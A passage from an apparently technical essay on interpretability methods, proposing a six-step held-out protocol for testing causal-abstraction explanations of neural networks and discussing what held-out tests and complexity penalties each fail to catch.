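The formula doesn't fully capture what it means for an explanation to be hard to vary. Suppose a search has filled a routing table with the best entry for every prompt, and each entry saves more bits than it takes. Every small edit then makes the score worse, so the table counts as hard to vary. Yet if the model had behaved differently on a prompt, the researcher could have changed that entry without lengthening the table. New prompts reveal this weakness because the table has no entries for them.

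### Testing on new inputs

If new inputs expose bad explanations, one could drop the penalties and rely on held-out tests. A sound protocol for a combined model would have six steps:

1. Divide the inputs into three groups. For the 1,000 addition prompts, these could contain 600, 200 and 200.
2. Fit the alignment maps and the router on the first group. The router must be a rule or a classifier that can assign new inputs.
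3. Choose the layer, the size of the maps and the number of algorithms on the second group, then freeze everything.
4. Run swaps in which base and source both come from the third group. Score all hypotheses on the same swaps, including those between cells.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on a randomly initialized network of the same design.
6. Shuffle the routes among the test inputs, keep the number of inputs per algorithm the same, and score the model again.

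The first step divides inputs because dividing only the swaps would leave test prompts in the fitting data. If researchers fitted on a random 80% of all swaps, each prompt in a test swap would also appear in about 1,600 of the fitted swaps.

The separate group in step 3 prevents researchers from overfitting the test. If they compare K candidates on n independent swaps and report the best, its score exceeds its true IIA by at most

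$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}}$$

on average. With the 312 addition maps of Pîslar and colleagues and 100 separate pairs of prompts, this is 17 percentage points.

Step 5 tests whether the maps themselves supply the algorithm, as they did on some random networks until new names were used. Step 6 uses shuffling to isolate the router's contribution. If the base determines the route, two algorithms each apply to half the inputs, and their predictions always differ, then shuffling should reduce a router's IIA from 95% to about 50%. If the score hardly changes, the router adds nothing, however well the model fits. Shuffling only among inputs of the same kind is a stricter test.

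Naganna and colleagues' study of heuristics comes close to this protocol. For each operation and format, they used 100 prompts to choose neurons and reserved another 100 for interventions. They compared the chosen neurons with the same number of random ones, and used permutation tests for the heuristic labels. However, comparing with random neurons is a weaker control than using a random network, because it doesn't test whether the selection procedure would also find a convincing circuit where none exists.

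Small tasks limit the precision of such a protocol. The 200 addition prompts in the test group form 39,800 swaps but only 100 pairs with no prompt in common, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points at an IIA of 90%. Holding out 16 of the 64 Boolean inputs leaves eight such pairs.

### What each check misses

A flexible map can mislead researchers even if it passes a held-out test. For example, the parasite features of Sutter and colleagues worked even on new sentences with new words. Held-out accuracy also doesn't determine which maps researchers should allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* distinguishes three views of how networks store information: in individual neurons, in linear subspaces, or in arbitrary non-linear form. Each view permits different maps, and a high score under the third view may come from the map's own computation.

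Routing tables have the opposite problem. A table gives no route for a new input, so it fails a held-out test even if it is correct. A network could have memorised an arbitrary list of exceptions, much as English speakers memorise irregular verbs. In that case a table is the right explanation for the listed inputs, and researchers can at least compare its description length with what it saves. A held-out test in effect rejects the table however much it saves. If the task consists of only 64 inputs, there may be no new ones that anyone wants to predict.

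Held-out tests also don't penalize unnecessary parts of an explanation that leave its predictions on the test inputs unchanged. An extra algorithm that applies to none of those inputs doesn't affect the score, and neither does an unnecessary condition that is true of all of them. When two explanations predict new interventions equally well, a length penalty favours the one without these additions.

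A complexity penalty cannot rule out a spurious map that is as short as a genuine one. For example, the rotation that produced the false gender feature in GPT-2 Medium takes no more numbers to describe than one that finds a real feature. A short rule can also fit every tested input and fail on other kinds of input.
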